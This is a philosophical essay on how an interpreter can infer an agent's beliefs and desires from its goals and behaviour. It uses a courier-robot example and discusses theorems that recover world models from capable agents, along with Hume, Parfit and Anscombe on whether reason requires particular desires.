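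Suppose she can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the number is odd, or the same price for a bet on even. Before looking, she should decline both. If she looks, she will buy whichever bet is going to lose. The example works only if she can't tell exactly what evidence she has, since otherwise she could work out that only 53 would have left her with those three possibilities. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like this. Ahmed and Salow conclude that you should make your act depend on the answer to a question, and look first only when looking is a way to do that. The robot follows this advice if it takes the short route when the bridge is open and the long route when it isn't.

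### From the goal to the belief, and back again

Suppose we see the robot stop where it has a clear view of the bridge, and the barrier is down. Its goal requires it to find out whether the bridge is open, and we can see the answer, so without examining its memory we conclude that it believes the bridge is closed. On a foggy day, its goal would still require it to find out, but we could attribute to it only the credence that its earlier evidence supports. That might be 0.7 if it had found the bridge open on seven out of ten similar mornings.

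We can also reason from the robot's behavior to its beliefs. Let p be its credence that the bridge is open. The short route then has an expected utility of p, and the long route 0.6. If the robot takes the short route, its credence must be at least 0.6, provided it knows the odds on the long route and chooses the better option. If it would switch to the long route once roadworks ended there and the chance of success rose to 0.8, its credence must be at most 0.8. We could measure the credence as precisely as we liked by further varying the long route's chance of success.

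Even a decision to stop and look is evidence of what the robot believes. Suppose that looking would lower its chance of success by 0.1, whichever route it then took. If it were nearly certain that the bridge was open or that it was closed, the information would not make up for that loss. Doing the same calculation for every value of p shows that the robot should stop only if its credence is between 0.25 and about 0.83. So an interpreter who sees it stop can conclude that it was unsure, even before the robot finds out the answer.

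All these inferences depend on the goal. If we did not know whether the robot wanted to deliver the parcel or lose it, we could not infer from its choice of the short route whether it expected the bridge to be open.

### Evidence and usefulness

The robot ought, in the instrumental sense, to find out about the bridge because doing so will help it deliver the parcel. But a useful belief need not be true or well supported, so it doesn't follow that the robot ought to believe whatever will help it deliver the parcel.

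Stich uses this point against an argument he finds in Dennett, that natural selection favors true beliefs, so we can expect evolved creatures to have mostly true ones. Stich replies that selection favors beliefs that help a creature survive and reproduce. Suppose an animal lives among many kinds of suitable food and falls ill after eating one of them. It might do very well if it at once concluded that everything similar was poisonous. Most of these beliefs could be false, but avoiding safe food would lose the animal only a few meals, whereas eating something poisonous might kill it. An interpreter who attributed only the beliefs that the animal's evidence supported would be wrong about what it believed.

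The animal's caution does not prove that it has false beliefs, though. Suppose its credence that a berry is poisonous is only 0.05, but being poisoned would be 100 times as bad as a meal is good. The expected utility of eating the berry is (0.95 × 1) − (0.05 × 100) = −4.05, so the animal should leave it alone. An animal that could keep track of both the probability and the stakes would not need to exaggerate the danger. Stich's case is most convincing for simpler creatures that can only classify a food as safe or poisonous.

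Some philosophers hold that evidential norms are instrumental. Papineau defends a version of this view in his half of Papineau and Tanney (1999), *Normativity and Judgement*. He argues that we ought to form beliefs by reliable methods in the same way that we ought to tune a car well if we want it to go fast. In both cases, the "ought" comes from an end that we have personal or moral reasons to pursue. True beliefs always have some value when they bear on what we do, because they help us satisfy whatever desires we have. But Papineau denies that everyone always has a reason to seek the truth. He imagines an elderly man who avoids all evidence about his chance of developing cancer because he knows the truth would probably upset him. Papineau thinks the man is doing nothing wrong if there is nothing he could do about it. Good's theorem does not show otherwise, because it applies only when getting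 the information has no drawbacks, and this information would probably upset him.

The philosopher Thomas Kelly objected that what we have reason to believe does not seem to depend on our goals in the way this view implies. Suppose you are looking forward to a film and hope not to find out how it ends, but a reliable friend tells you that the butler did it. You now have a strong reason to believe this, although the belief serves none of your goals and frustrates one of them. If evidential norms were only advice on achieving our own goals, it is hard to see why you should believe what your friend's testimony supports. One reply is that the relevant goals belong to our communities, which benefit when their members follow the evidence. Kelly's side can answer that the testimony would support the belief just as well if no community had any use for it.

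The two examples differ in that the elderly man avoids getting evidence, while you already have yours. Papineau notes that his own cases all involve avoiding or seeking out evidence, and he doubts that people can refuse to believe what their existing evidence supports. He also describes a man who spends a month counting the blades of grass in his garden. We would consider this a complete waste of time but would not deny that he knows how many there are.

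An interpreter can therefore use both kinds of "ought" without deciding whether one derives from the other. She uses the agent's goals to work out what it should investigate, and the evidence it has gathered to work out what it should believe. The robot with the poor sensor had no reason to consult it, but if it happens to get a reading of "closed", its credence should still fall from 0.7 to about 0.61. Updating may be instrumentally useful too, since the robot will need the lower figure if a second sensor also reads "closed".

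### Why the bridging premise is plausible for beliefs

So far, we have worked out what the robot ought to believe. To conclude that it actually believes this, we also need the bridging premise. Stich's argument shows that we can't establish this premise just by pointing out that selection or a designer has favored useful beliefs. For beliefs that bear on a known goal, a better reason to accept the premise is that perception and learning tend to correct mistakes.

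If the robot wrongly believes that the bridge is open, it will drive up to the barrier and have to stop. The barrier is clear evidence that it was mistaken about something that matters to its goal, and if it can learn, it will be less confident next time. Finding the bridge closed will not correct the robot's goal in the same way.

This correction works less well when a false belief leads an agent to avoid the evidence against it. If the robot wrongly believes that the bridge is closed, it will take the long route every day and may never come near enough to find out. An animal that thinks a harmless food is poisonous will stop eating it, and so never learn that it is safe. In such cases, we have less reason to assume that the agent believes what is true.

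The bridging premise also holds only as far as an agent's attention, memory and ability to calculate allow. Papineau points out that we want our methods of forming beliefs to be reliable, economical and informative about things that matter, and that these aims usually conflict. He thinks people normally rely on "quick and dirty" methods, which often give wrong answers in psychologists' experiments, but can deliberately use more reliable ones when it matters. He uses this to explain how a species that reasons so badly could send a man to the moon. If he is right, we should be more willing to assume that an engineer has the right figure for a rocket's fuel than that she has added up her lunch bill correctly.

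Memory can fail even when a great deal depends on it, as when Stich's astronaut forgot to allow for the asteroid outside his window. Some calculations are also too long for anyone to finish in time. If the robot's city had 20 bridges, each of which could be open or closed, there would be more than a million possible combinations. A robot that worked through all of them before setting off might never deliver anything, so its designers might sensibly have it consider only the three nearest bridges. An interpreter who knew the robot's goal and what its camera could see, but didn't know about this shortcut, would credit it with beliefs about the 17 bridges it never considered.

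## Formal results on what an agent with given goals must know

Suppose the courier robot takes the short route whenever the bridge is open and never when it is closed. Something inside it must be keeping track of the bridge, or it would sometimes go the wrong way. We can conclude this without assuming that robots mostly believe what they ought to, because we only need to know that the robot succeeds, which we can check by watching it. Computer scientists have proved several theorems of this kind, which start from a specified goal and a standard of success and derive what information an agent must have, though having that information is not always much like having a belief.

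### What a task requires a robot to know

Brafman, Halpern and Shoham (1998), in *On the Knowledge Requirements of Tasks*, analyzed what a robot must know to carry out a task. Computer scientists in this tradition say that a robot knows something if it is true in every situation in which the robot could have its current internal state, meaning everything in its memory and sensors at that moment.

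The courier example shows how a requirement follows from this definition. Suppose the robot's task requires that it never take the short route when the bridge is closed, and it is in internal state m when it sets off on that route. Its actions depend only on its internal state, so if it could also be in state m when the bridge was closed, it would take the short route then too and break the rule. A robot that never breaks the rule can therefore be in state m only when the bridge is open. By the definition, a robot in state m knows that the bridge is open.

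Very simple machines can have knowledge in this sense. A toy car would know that the bridge was closed if the falling barrier pulled a string that turned its wheels. But a robot whose sensor was right 99 times out of 100 would never know whether the bridge was open, because a single exception rules out knowledge. The definition also brings back the closure principle, since whatever follows from what a robot knows is true in all the same situations. Stich's engineer Oscar would count as knowing the equation that his data implied six months before anyone could derive it.

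None of this matters much to an engineer deciding which sensors to buy. In *Knowledge Considerations in Robotics and Distribution of Robotic Tasks*, Brafman and Shoham defined the "knowledge complexity" of a task and the "knowledge capability" of a robot, and used these ideas to divide work among robots automatically. For example, if the courier cannot see the bridge, another robot with a camera could report on it.

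### Attributing beliefs to a program from what it does

Brafman and Tennenholtz (1997), in *Modeling agents as qualitative decision makers*, describe a program by its beliefs, its preferences and its decision strategy (the rule it uses to choose an action). They then search for beliefs consistent with the program's actions and with whatever else we know about it. Each observed action rules out some of the candidate beliefs.

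The approach is qualitative, meaning that it uses no probabilities. We can treat a program's beliefs as the set of possibilities it has not ruled out. The program might follow maximin, the rule of choosing the act whose worst possible outcome is best. Suppose the courier values a quick delivery by the short route at 10, a slow delivery by the long route at 6 and a failed delivery at 0, and that the long route now never fails. If the courier follows maximin and takes the short route, it must have ruled out that the bridge is closed. Otherwise the worst outcome of the short route would be 0, and it would have preferred the certain 6. If it takes the long route, it may believe that the bridge is closed or have no belief either way.

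Now suppose the courier is an optimist and chooses the act whose *best* possible outcome is best. If it takes the short route, we learn only that it considers it possible that the bridge is open. So an interpreter who knows the courier's utilities but is wrong about its decision rule will attribute the wrong beliefs.

Brafman and Tennenholtz identified a class of "goal-seeking" agents that can always be modeled this way. When several sets of beliefs fit, as when the courier takes the long route, they offer two criteria for choosing among them and show when the criteria leave only one set. *Towards Action Prediction Using a Mental-Level Model* applies the approach to prediction. An interpreter fits beliefs to the program's past actions, updates them for anything the program has observed since, and predicts that the program will do what is best given the updated beliefs.

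Beliefs attributed in this way can be false, since a courier that has concluded a bridge is open may still find it closed. The method shows only that certain beliefs would make sense of what the program did, not that the program needed them to do it.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a theorem that seemed to show this, in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room.

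They proved much less than their title claims. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, point out that the theorem establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, meaning it always responds to the same state in the same way. The function may be trivial. Suppose leaving the plug out stops a sink from overflowing whether the tap is off, dripping or fully open. Someone who always leaves the plug out is an optimal regulator of the sink, and her response is a deterministic function of the tap's position. But nobody could learn anything about the tap from her response, so it is strange to call it a model.

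In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator must store information about the system before it learns which of several tasks it must perform. Suppose two pieces of information support different credences about the system, and at least one of the possible tasks calls for a different act in each case. If the regulator stored both pieces in the same way, it would do badly if that task came up. So if the range of possible tasks is wide enough, whatever the regulator stores must distinguish between any two sets of credences that its information might support. This conclusion does not apply to the person at the sink, because she has only one task and the same response is always right for it.

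### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt, of Google DeepMind, kept the task fixed and varied the environment. Suppose the harbor office raises a red flag whenever the bridge closes, and the courier can see the flag but not the bridge. Ordinarily, it should take the long route when the flag is up. If somebody tells it that a prankster raised the flag, it should ignore the flag. If somebody tells it that the bridge has jammed shut, it should take the long route and expect to see the flag. To respond correctly in all three cases, it has to know that closing the bridge raises the flag and that raising the flag does not close the bridge, which is more than knowing that the two go together.

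The prank is an example of an intervention, a change that someone makes to one part of the environment from outside. Richens and Everitt consider local interventions, which change a variable in a way that doesn't depend on the others, for example by fixing its value or reversing it. They measure an agent's success by its regret, written δ:

δ = EU(best policy) − EU(agent's policy)

The result assumes that we know the agent's utility function, that the agent knows which intervention has taken place, and that its regret stays below δ for every local intervention and every random mixture of them. It also assumes that no single policy (a rule for choosing an act given what the agent observes) would be best in every environment, and that the agent's choice does not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. The courier meets this last condition because the bridge opens and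 closes regardless of which route the courier takes.

If the regret is zero, the agent's policies determine the complete causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its utility, including variables it never observes. If the regret is small, the policies determine an approximate causal model whose errors grow in proportion to δ, though it may omit some weak causal connections. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that anyone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for all these interventions.

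The proof works by finding mixtures of interventions between which the agent changes its mind. Suppose we want to know the probability p that the bridge will stay open if someone floods the river by opening a dam. We tell the courier that a random device will flood the river with probability q, and will otherwise lock the bridge open. The short route will then succeed with probability qp + (1 − q), and the long route, as in the original example, with probability 0.6. The two are equal when:

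q = 0.4 / (1 − p)

When q is small, the bridge will probably be open and the courier should take the short route. We increase q until it switches to the long route. If it switches when q is 4/7, then p must be 0.3. We can then repeat this for a river that someone has artificially lowered. If the courier now takes the short route whatever q is, p must be at least 0.6. In that case, we have the device lock the bridge closed instead of open. The short route then succeeds with probability qp, so the courier should switch to it when q reaches 0.6 / p. If it switches when q is 2/3, then p is 0.9 instead of 0.3, so we can conclude that the height of the river affects the bridge, even if the courier has never seen the river.

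The theorem covers "almost all" environments because the method fails in a few whose parameters are finely balanced. If a variable changes the spread of outcomes but not their average, an agent that maximizes expected utility has no reason to respond to it, so the agent's behavior will not reveal what it knows about that variable.

Few real agents could fully satisfy the conditions. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions from the first day without experimenting on anyone, she must know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. That seems right, but no doctor copes well with *every* possible change to her patients. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal less of the causal structure. The restriction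 to choices that don't change the environment looks less serious, because according to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which an agent's acts do change its environment.

### Recovering a world model from an agent with many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) kept the environment fixed and varied the goals. They use "world model" to mean a set of approximate transition probabilities. A transition probability, written P_ss′(a), is the chance that the environment will move from state s to state s′ if the agent takes action a.

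The environment has finitely many states, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as getting to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or choices between such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth, n. The agent does not choose at random, and for every goal up to depth n it succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40 percent of the time.

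Suppose that pressing a button at the river opens a gate with some probability p, and that the gate closes again after each attempt. The robot also has a bell and a horn. We can estimate p as follows:

1. Offer the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can ring its bell and then press the button ten times, with the gate opening at most k times. Or it can sound its horn and then press the button ten times, with the gate opening more than k times.
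2. Note whether it starts with the bell or the horn.
3. Repeat this for each k from 0 to 10, and find the value k* at which it switches from the horn to the bell.
4. Divide k* by the number of presses to get the estimate of p.

The robot has to commit itself before it touches the button, so its first move shows which result it treats as more likely. If N is the number of presses, the most it can hope for after ringing the bell is the binomial probability of at most k openings:

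P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(N, r) × p^r × (1 − p)^(N−r)

The sum runs over every r from 0 to k, and C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r of the N presses. If p is 0.37, the chance of at most three openings in ten presses is 0.46, and of at most four is 0.71. The best robot will therefore sound the horn when k is 3 and ring the bell when k is 4, so we will estimate p as 0.4. With 100 presses it would switch at 37, and we would get the correct estimate of 0.37.

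In general, if p̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues proved that:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each press counts as two sub-goals, one for reaching the gate and pressing the button and one for the result. The bell or horn adds one more, so 100 presses give a depth of 201. If p is 0.37 and the robot is as good as possible, the error is at most 0.05. If the robot succeeds only a tenth as often as the best robot, the error could be as large as 0.15, but with 10,000 presses it would again be below 0.02.

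Even a robot that only has to be a tenth as good as the best one must know this much, because in a long enough series of presses, one of the two results is nearly always a safe choice and the other is nearly hopeless. If p is 0.37, a thousand presses will almost certainly open the gate more than 300 times. A robot that rang its bell and committed itself to at most 300 would almost never succeed, when it could have succeeded almost every time by choosing the other result.

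The bound is less useful for rare events. If the gate opens once in a thousand presses, after 100 presses the error could be about 0.003, which is three times the probability. So a robot can do well at these goals and still know almost nothing about unlikely outcomes.

#### The exception for short horizons

Richens and colleagues proved that the result fails for myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limits on any transition probability. Suppose the robot has two buttons and wants the gate to open at once. It only needs to know which button is more likely to work, so it will press the left one whether the left and right buttons' chances are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.02 and 0.01.

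This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which one choice of route put a limit on the courier's credence that the bridge was open. That calculation relied on a long route whose chance of success we already knew and could vary, whereas the myopic robot's two buttons both have unknown chances. The longer goals supply the missing scale by counting openings over many presses, because the arithmetic of repeated trials is the same whatever the robot is pressing.

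#### What happens when the agent is less reliable

The theorem assumes that the agent meets its standard of success for every relevant goal. To see what happens when an agent does not, Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. But a simplified version of the procedure recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

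The model it recovers contains less causal information than the one in the 2024 result. It includes what will probably happen to the flag and the bridge after each thing the robot might do, but when the two change together, it does not generally show which one affects the other. An agent can therefore be good at many goals in a familiar environment without having the knowledge it would need if someone changed how that environment works.

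### Chance, hidden states and uneven ability

Several papers in 2026 relaxed these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random. The extension applies only to agents that achieve more than half of the best possible success rate, because a robot that tossed a coin between the bell and the horn would achieve half without knowing anything about the gate.

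Cifuentes also found simpler goals that work for agents that do not randomize. We can ask the robot to choose between one opening and a run of failures. If p is 0.37, it should prefer two failures in a row (probability about 0.40) to one opening, and one opening to three failures in a row (probability 0.25). These two choices show that p is between about 0.32 and 0.38. As the runs get longer, the error shrinks faster than in the original bound.

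Surprisingly, Cifuentes's result holds even if the agent cannot see what state it is in. A robot that could not tell whether the gate had opened would still have to choose correctly between the bell and the horn. After that it could wander about pressing things at random, since the goals have no time limit, and it would never find out whether it had succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might be false if the robot lost something by taking longer. The theorem also depends on goals that refer to the real state of the gate. If they referred only to what the robot could observe, a robot that observed nothing could be optimal without knowing anything about the gate.

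*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi 2026) examines goals of that second kind. Its agents bet on what they will observe after a given series of actions, and have to do well only on average. If one side of a bet has a 0.75 chance of winning and the other 0.25, an agent that picks the wrong side with probability w falls short of the best success rate by a proportion of 2w/3. If it falls short by no more than a tenth, it picks the wrong side at most 15 percent of the time. If two histories call for opposite bets, an agent whose memory was the same after both would have to bet the same way each time and would lose too often. So an agent that does well must remember enough to tell the histories apart, which makes its memory behave like a set of credences about what it will observe next. But it need not know the hidden causes of what it observes, because different hidden causes can produce the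 same observations.

Nayebi also proved that even perfect transition probabilities can leave open what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Suppose each of two buttons opens the gate half the time. They might always work on the same occasions, or one might work exactly when the other would not. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. So a robot could judge very well which button to press next without knowing whether the other button would have worked last time.

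Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, objected that real agents are good at some things and bad at others. They proved that if an agent is less than optimal and takes only its current state and goal into account, then no fixed failure rate below 1 will hold for goals of every depth. Such an agent can't keep count of how often the gate has opened, and many deep goals require counting, so this result matters less than it may seem to. Their more useful result is that if an agent does well on the goals that test a particular transition, its choices must accurately reflect that transition's probability, however badly it does elsewhere. For example, an agent that shops online might have an accurate model of how to log in and a very poor one of how returns work. To certify an agent in this way, the tester must already know the true probability, so the procedure tests the agent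 and can't be used to learn about the world.

### From a recoverable model to a belief

These theorems show that, for some beliefs, an agent's record of success can replace the bridging premise. Richens and colleagues similarly say that competence, unlike a world model, can be measured directly. But in most of these results, success also ties the recovered probabilities to the truth, which is a limitation because an interpreter often wants to know what an agent believes when it is wrong.

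To deal with this, Richens and colleagues suggest assuming that the agent's behavior is nearly optimal according to its own model, rather than in the real world. The same procedure will then recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. If the robot wrongly thinks that the gate opens 80 percent of the time, it will switch from the horn to the bell at about 80 presses out of 100. However, this version assumes that the agent has a model, which is what the original theorem was supposed to prove.

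An agent also may not use the model that we can recover from its choices. A robot could choose between the bell and the horn by looking up k in a table with 101 rows. The first 37 rows, for k from 0 to 36, list "horn" and the rest list "bell." We could recover the probability of 0.37 perfectly from the robot's choices. But no row contains that number, and the robot could not use it for anything else, such as deciding whether to try the gate or go around by the road. Whoever wrote the table may have known how often the gate opens, but it would be odd to say that the robot believes anything about it.

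A robot that could achieve every goal of a given depth would be harder to dismiss as merely following a table. Cifuentes points out that the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table that covered them all would soon be too large to build. Storing the transition probabilities and working out what to do would take much less memory. That is a good reason to suspect that a capable agent of modest size does something like this, but it is not part of the proof, which needs only a small set of either-or goals.

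Richens and colleagues accept that their theorem does not show what an agent does with its model or what it knows in any deeper sense. Levine likewise notes that the theorem about causal models leaves open whether the agent represents the model internally. Richens and colleagues' term "world model" does not clarify this, because researchers apply it to very different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators and learned simulators among them. These gaps would probably not trouble Dennett, who thinks that anything whose behavior we can reliably predict by attributing beliefs to it really has them. But he might hesitate to attribute beliefs to the table, because we can predict its behavior just as well by reading it.

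Better evidence comes from examining an agent's internal workings. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This shows that the network used the representation, which could not have been established from its moves alone. Examining an agent's internal workings can also reveal knowledge that isn't apparent from its behavior, because an agent with an accurate model may still plan badly and fail.

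All these results also depend on knowing the agent's goals. Levine notes that we cannot infer both an agent's goals and its model of the world from its behavior alone. Richens and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the goals themselves. Their robot will try for few openings or many, depending on what we ask. We can infer from its choices how often it expects the gate to open, but not whether it would want the gate open if nobody had asked.

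## Whether reason requires any basic desires

Richens and colleagues could work out what their robot believed because they had specified what it wanted. We don't specify what a stranger wants, so to attribute basic desires to her by normative attribution, we would have to identify some that she ought to have. The most ambitious proposal is that reason requires certain basic desires of everyone. A competent chess player who looks at the board has to believe that the bishop attacks her rook, whatever her upbringing or tastes. If any rational person likewise had to want certain things for their own sake, we could attribute those desires to the stranger before she said anything.

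### Hume on means and ends

The best-known argument against this proposal is in Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), in the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." The passions include desires as well as emotions, and Hume meant that we can use reason to work out how to get what we want, but not to work out what to want.

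Hume thought that reasoning can discover only the relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Without some such desire, the total would not move him to act. Likewise, if we care about neither a cause nor its effect, it will not matter to us that one produces the other. He concluded that reason cannot oppose a desire either, because only a contrary motive could do that, and reasoning alone never produces one.

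According to Hume, a desire can be unreasonable only if it comes with a false judgment. Someone may long for a fruit that he wrongly believes is delicious, or try to get something in a way that won't work. Even then, Hume says, the judgment is at fault, not the desire, and the longing for the fruit stops once the person learns that it isn't delicious. Where there is no mistake, Hume does not think it contrary to reason to let the whole world perish to avoid a scratched finger, or to accept total ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort.

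Part of Hume's argument is that a passion does not represent anything. He says that being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. That is hard to believe of desires, since Brown's desire for spiders, unlike his height, is about something. Hume could give up this claim and still hold that no desire is false, because Brown has made no mistake about the world if his collection stays empty. But Parfit (1984) objects in *Reasons and Persons* that a desire need not be false to be irrational. We have reasons for acting as well as for believing, so a desire could be irrational because nobody has any reason to pursue its object.

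Hume also explained why people think that reason requires certain desires. The love of life and kindness to children usually cause so little agitation that we mistake them for conclusions of reasoning. Hume thought they were natural instincts. If we agree with him, we could still suppose that the stranger on the train loves life, but we would be relying on what we know about human beings rather than on a requirement of reason.

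### What coherence and full information rule out

Many of Hume's successors also accept that desires can be criticised for failing to fit together, even if no desire is irrational by itself. Parfit gives the example of someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Suppose Brown prefers a jumping spider to a wolf spider, a crab spider to a jumping spider, and a wolf spider to a crab spider. If he starts with a wolf spider and will pay a dollar for each exchange he prefers, a dealer can trade with him three times, after which he has his wolf spider back and is $3 poorer.

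This kind of criticism cannot settle what Brown should collect, or whether Brown should collect at all. Reversing all of a person's coherent preferences produces another coherent set. If a utility function U describes coherent preferences, then so does −U. A chess computer built to win and one built to lose can both be perfectly coherent, so we cannot infer from a machine's coherence whether it wants to keep its rook.

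Even this modest requirement is disputed. In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett defend ambivalence, which they understand as having inconsistent desires and leaving the conflict unresolved. A father might want his daughter to take a job abroad because it would suit her perfectly, and also want her to stay. It is not obvious that he ought to give up either desire, whereas if he believed both that she would go and that she would stay, he would have to give up one of those beliefs.

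A more demanding test is what someone would want if she knew all the relevant facts and had thought them through. Kelley uses such a test to define value in *Cognitive Naturalism in Metaethics*. Something is good relative to a person if she would be motivated toward it after considering enough facts about it that no further facts would put her off. This test would rule out the longing for the disappointing fruit, but it might not rule out a preference for one's finger over the world, since someone could know everything about both and still have it. Kelley accepts this, and holds that we can never show a logically consistent desire to be unjustified just by pointing to its object or to how it arose. But Kelley also notes that we ordinarily talk as if we could criticize what people want for its own sake, and thinks that anyone who considers this impossible should give an argument.

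### Whether fully rational people would want the same things

Kelley's definition leaves open whether different people would end up with the same desires. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that they would. On his account, to say that someone has a reason to do something is to say that all fully rational people would want it done in her circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can.

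Unifying one's desires can change what one wants for its own sake. Suppose a man wants each of his three sons to get a good education but doesn't care whether his daughter gets one. He may realize that a general desire for his children to do well would make sense of these three desires, and then start to want an education for his daughter too. Michael Smith pointed out that moral arguments often produce agreement, and he took this as a sign that enough reasoning of this kind would lead everyone to agree.

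But the desires someone ends up with after reasoning may depend on the desires he starts with. The same man could unify his desires by adopting a general desire for boys to get ahead, which explains both his concern for his sons and his indifference to his daughter. Michael Smith could say that no fully rational person would do this, but Parfit points out the difficulty with a similar claim about people who think clearly. If we define clear thinking so that it excludes certain desires, we have to decide in advance which desires are irrational, which is what the definition was supposed to help us do. If we instead predict that clear thinkers would lose those desires, it is hard to know whether we are right.

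Even if fully rational people would agree, this would not tell us much about a particular stranger. Michael Smith allows that our tastes are part of our circumstances, so if you like wine and I like beer, fully rational people could all agree that you should have wine and I should have beer. They could also agree that a man with Brown's passion should go to Nevada, but we would have to know that a man had this passion before we could conclude that he should go.

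### Pain on future Tuesdays

Parfit argued that some patterns of desire are irrational in themselves. He imagined a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences on every day except Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, the man minds pain as much as anyone, but he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He makes no factual mistake, since he knows that the pain on Tuesday will be worse, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on the calendar. Parfit calls him irrational because the fact that the agony will fall on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

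Parfit expected some readers to find the case too bizarre to be useful, so he compared it with attitudes closer to our own. Most people care more about pain this afternoon than about pain in a few weeks. Parfit describes a man who cares equally about everything in the next 12 months and half as much about everything after that. This man would choose three weeks of pain 13 months from now over two weeks of pain 11 months from now, because half of three is less than two. Parfit thinks it may be defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away, but he finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it will come in week 53 instead of week 52.

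The philosopher Sharon Street replied in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that what matters to a person ultimately depends on the values she starts with. Someone with strange but perfectly coherent values, whom Street calls an ideally coherent eccentric, therefore need not be making a mistake. According to Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street says that if Parfit's man starts to mind the pain at midnight, it is almost as if a new person takes over his body every Tuesday, and the earlier man is plotting against the later one. Street therefore imagines another man, Indy, who stays indifferent all through Tuesday. He feels the pain but it doesn't distress him, a little like a monk who can detach himself from the heat of burning coals. It seems sensible for Indy to have an operation on a Tuesday, when it won't distress him.

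Chappell objects that Indy may simply prefer to have pains on days when they don't make him suffer. To test this, Chappell offers Indy a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday from a machine that also convinces him it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself. If Indy chooses the Wednesday suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses the machine, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. This is a good objection to using Indy as an example, but it doesn't refute Street's broader view. She can say that someone who chooses the machine has made no mistake, even though we cannot share his values. Chappell's case against this reply rests on the intuition that the choice is irrational.

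If Parfit is right, an interpreter who knows that a man dreads pain on Mondays and Wednesdays can conclude that he ought to dread it on Tuesdays too. This inference starts from a desire she already knows he has. To start without one, she needs a desire that reason requires of everybody, and the best candidate in Parfit's discussion is an aversion to one's own future agony. He thinks most of us would call it irrational to want, for no further reason, sensations that one will intensely dislike at the time. He leaves open whether reason also requires us to care about morality and the needs of others, and says that a lack of concern for others may be deplorable without being irrational. He thinks many desires, such as a love of cold showers or a hatred of the sound of squeaking chalk, could not be irrational at all.

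### A saucer of mud

Elizabeth Anscombe was more interested in whether we could understand a person who wanted just anything. In *Intention* (1957), she suggested telling somebody that you want a saucer of mud. He will probably ask what for. If you answer that you just want it, he won't know what to make of you. He might ask whether the mud is a symbol of something, or whether you enjoy the smell. Anscombe concluded that a person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good," a phrase quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (2009). He may be wrong to think that the mud has this good feature, but the feature must really be a form of good. If you said that the mud smelled like the river you grew up beside, your desire would make sense even if you were wrong about the smell.

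This condition, like David Lewis's demand that an interpretation make people's desires reasonable, limits what we can attribute to someone but does not require anyone to want any particular thing. There are many forms of good, and Brown could probably name several that he sees in spiders. Whims make the condition weaker still. Parfit quotes Thomas Nagel's example of someone who wants there to be parsley on the moon and tries to smuggle some onto a rocket, just because he likes the idea. Parfit calls this "an excellent whim," though he thinks wanting parsley in the sea would be a poor one. If liking the idea is enough, the person who wants a saucer of mud can say that he likes the idea.

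### Desire as seeing something as good

Anscombe's condition belongs to a tradition in which to desire something is to see it as good in some way. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, trace this view back at least to Aristotle, and say that most philosophers since Hume have assumed that a desire is essentially a state that moves us to act. If wanting something were a kind of judgment that it is good, evidence about what is good might correct our desires, just as evidence about a bridge corrects our beliefs about it. An interpreter's reasons for expecting people's beliefs to be mostly right might then extend to their desires.

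In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) criticizes a version of this view that he finds in Donald Davidson's work. A cook wants to improve the taste of a stew and believes that sage will improve it. Davidson thinks the cook would naturally express this desire by saying that improving the taste is desirable. Together with the belief about sage, this statement supports the conclusion that adding sage is desirable, so the desire seems to work like a premise in an argument.

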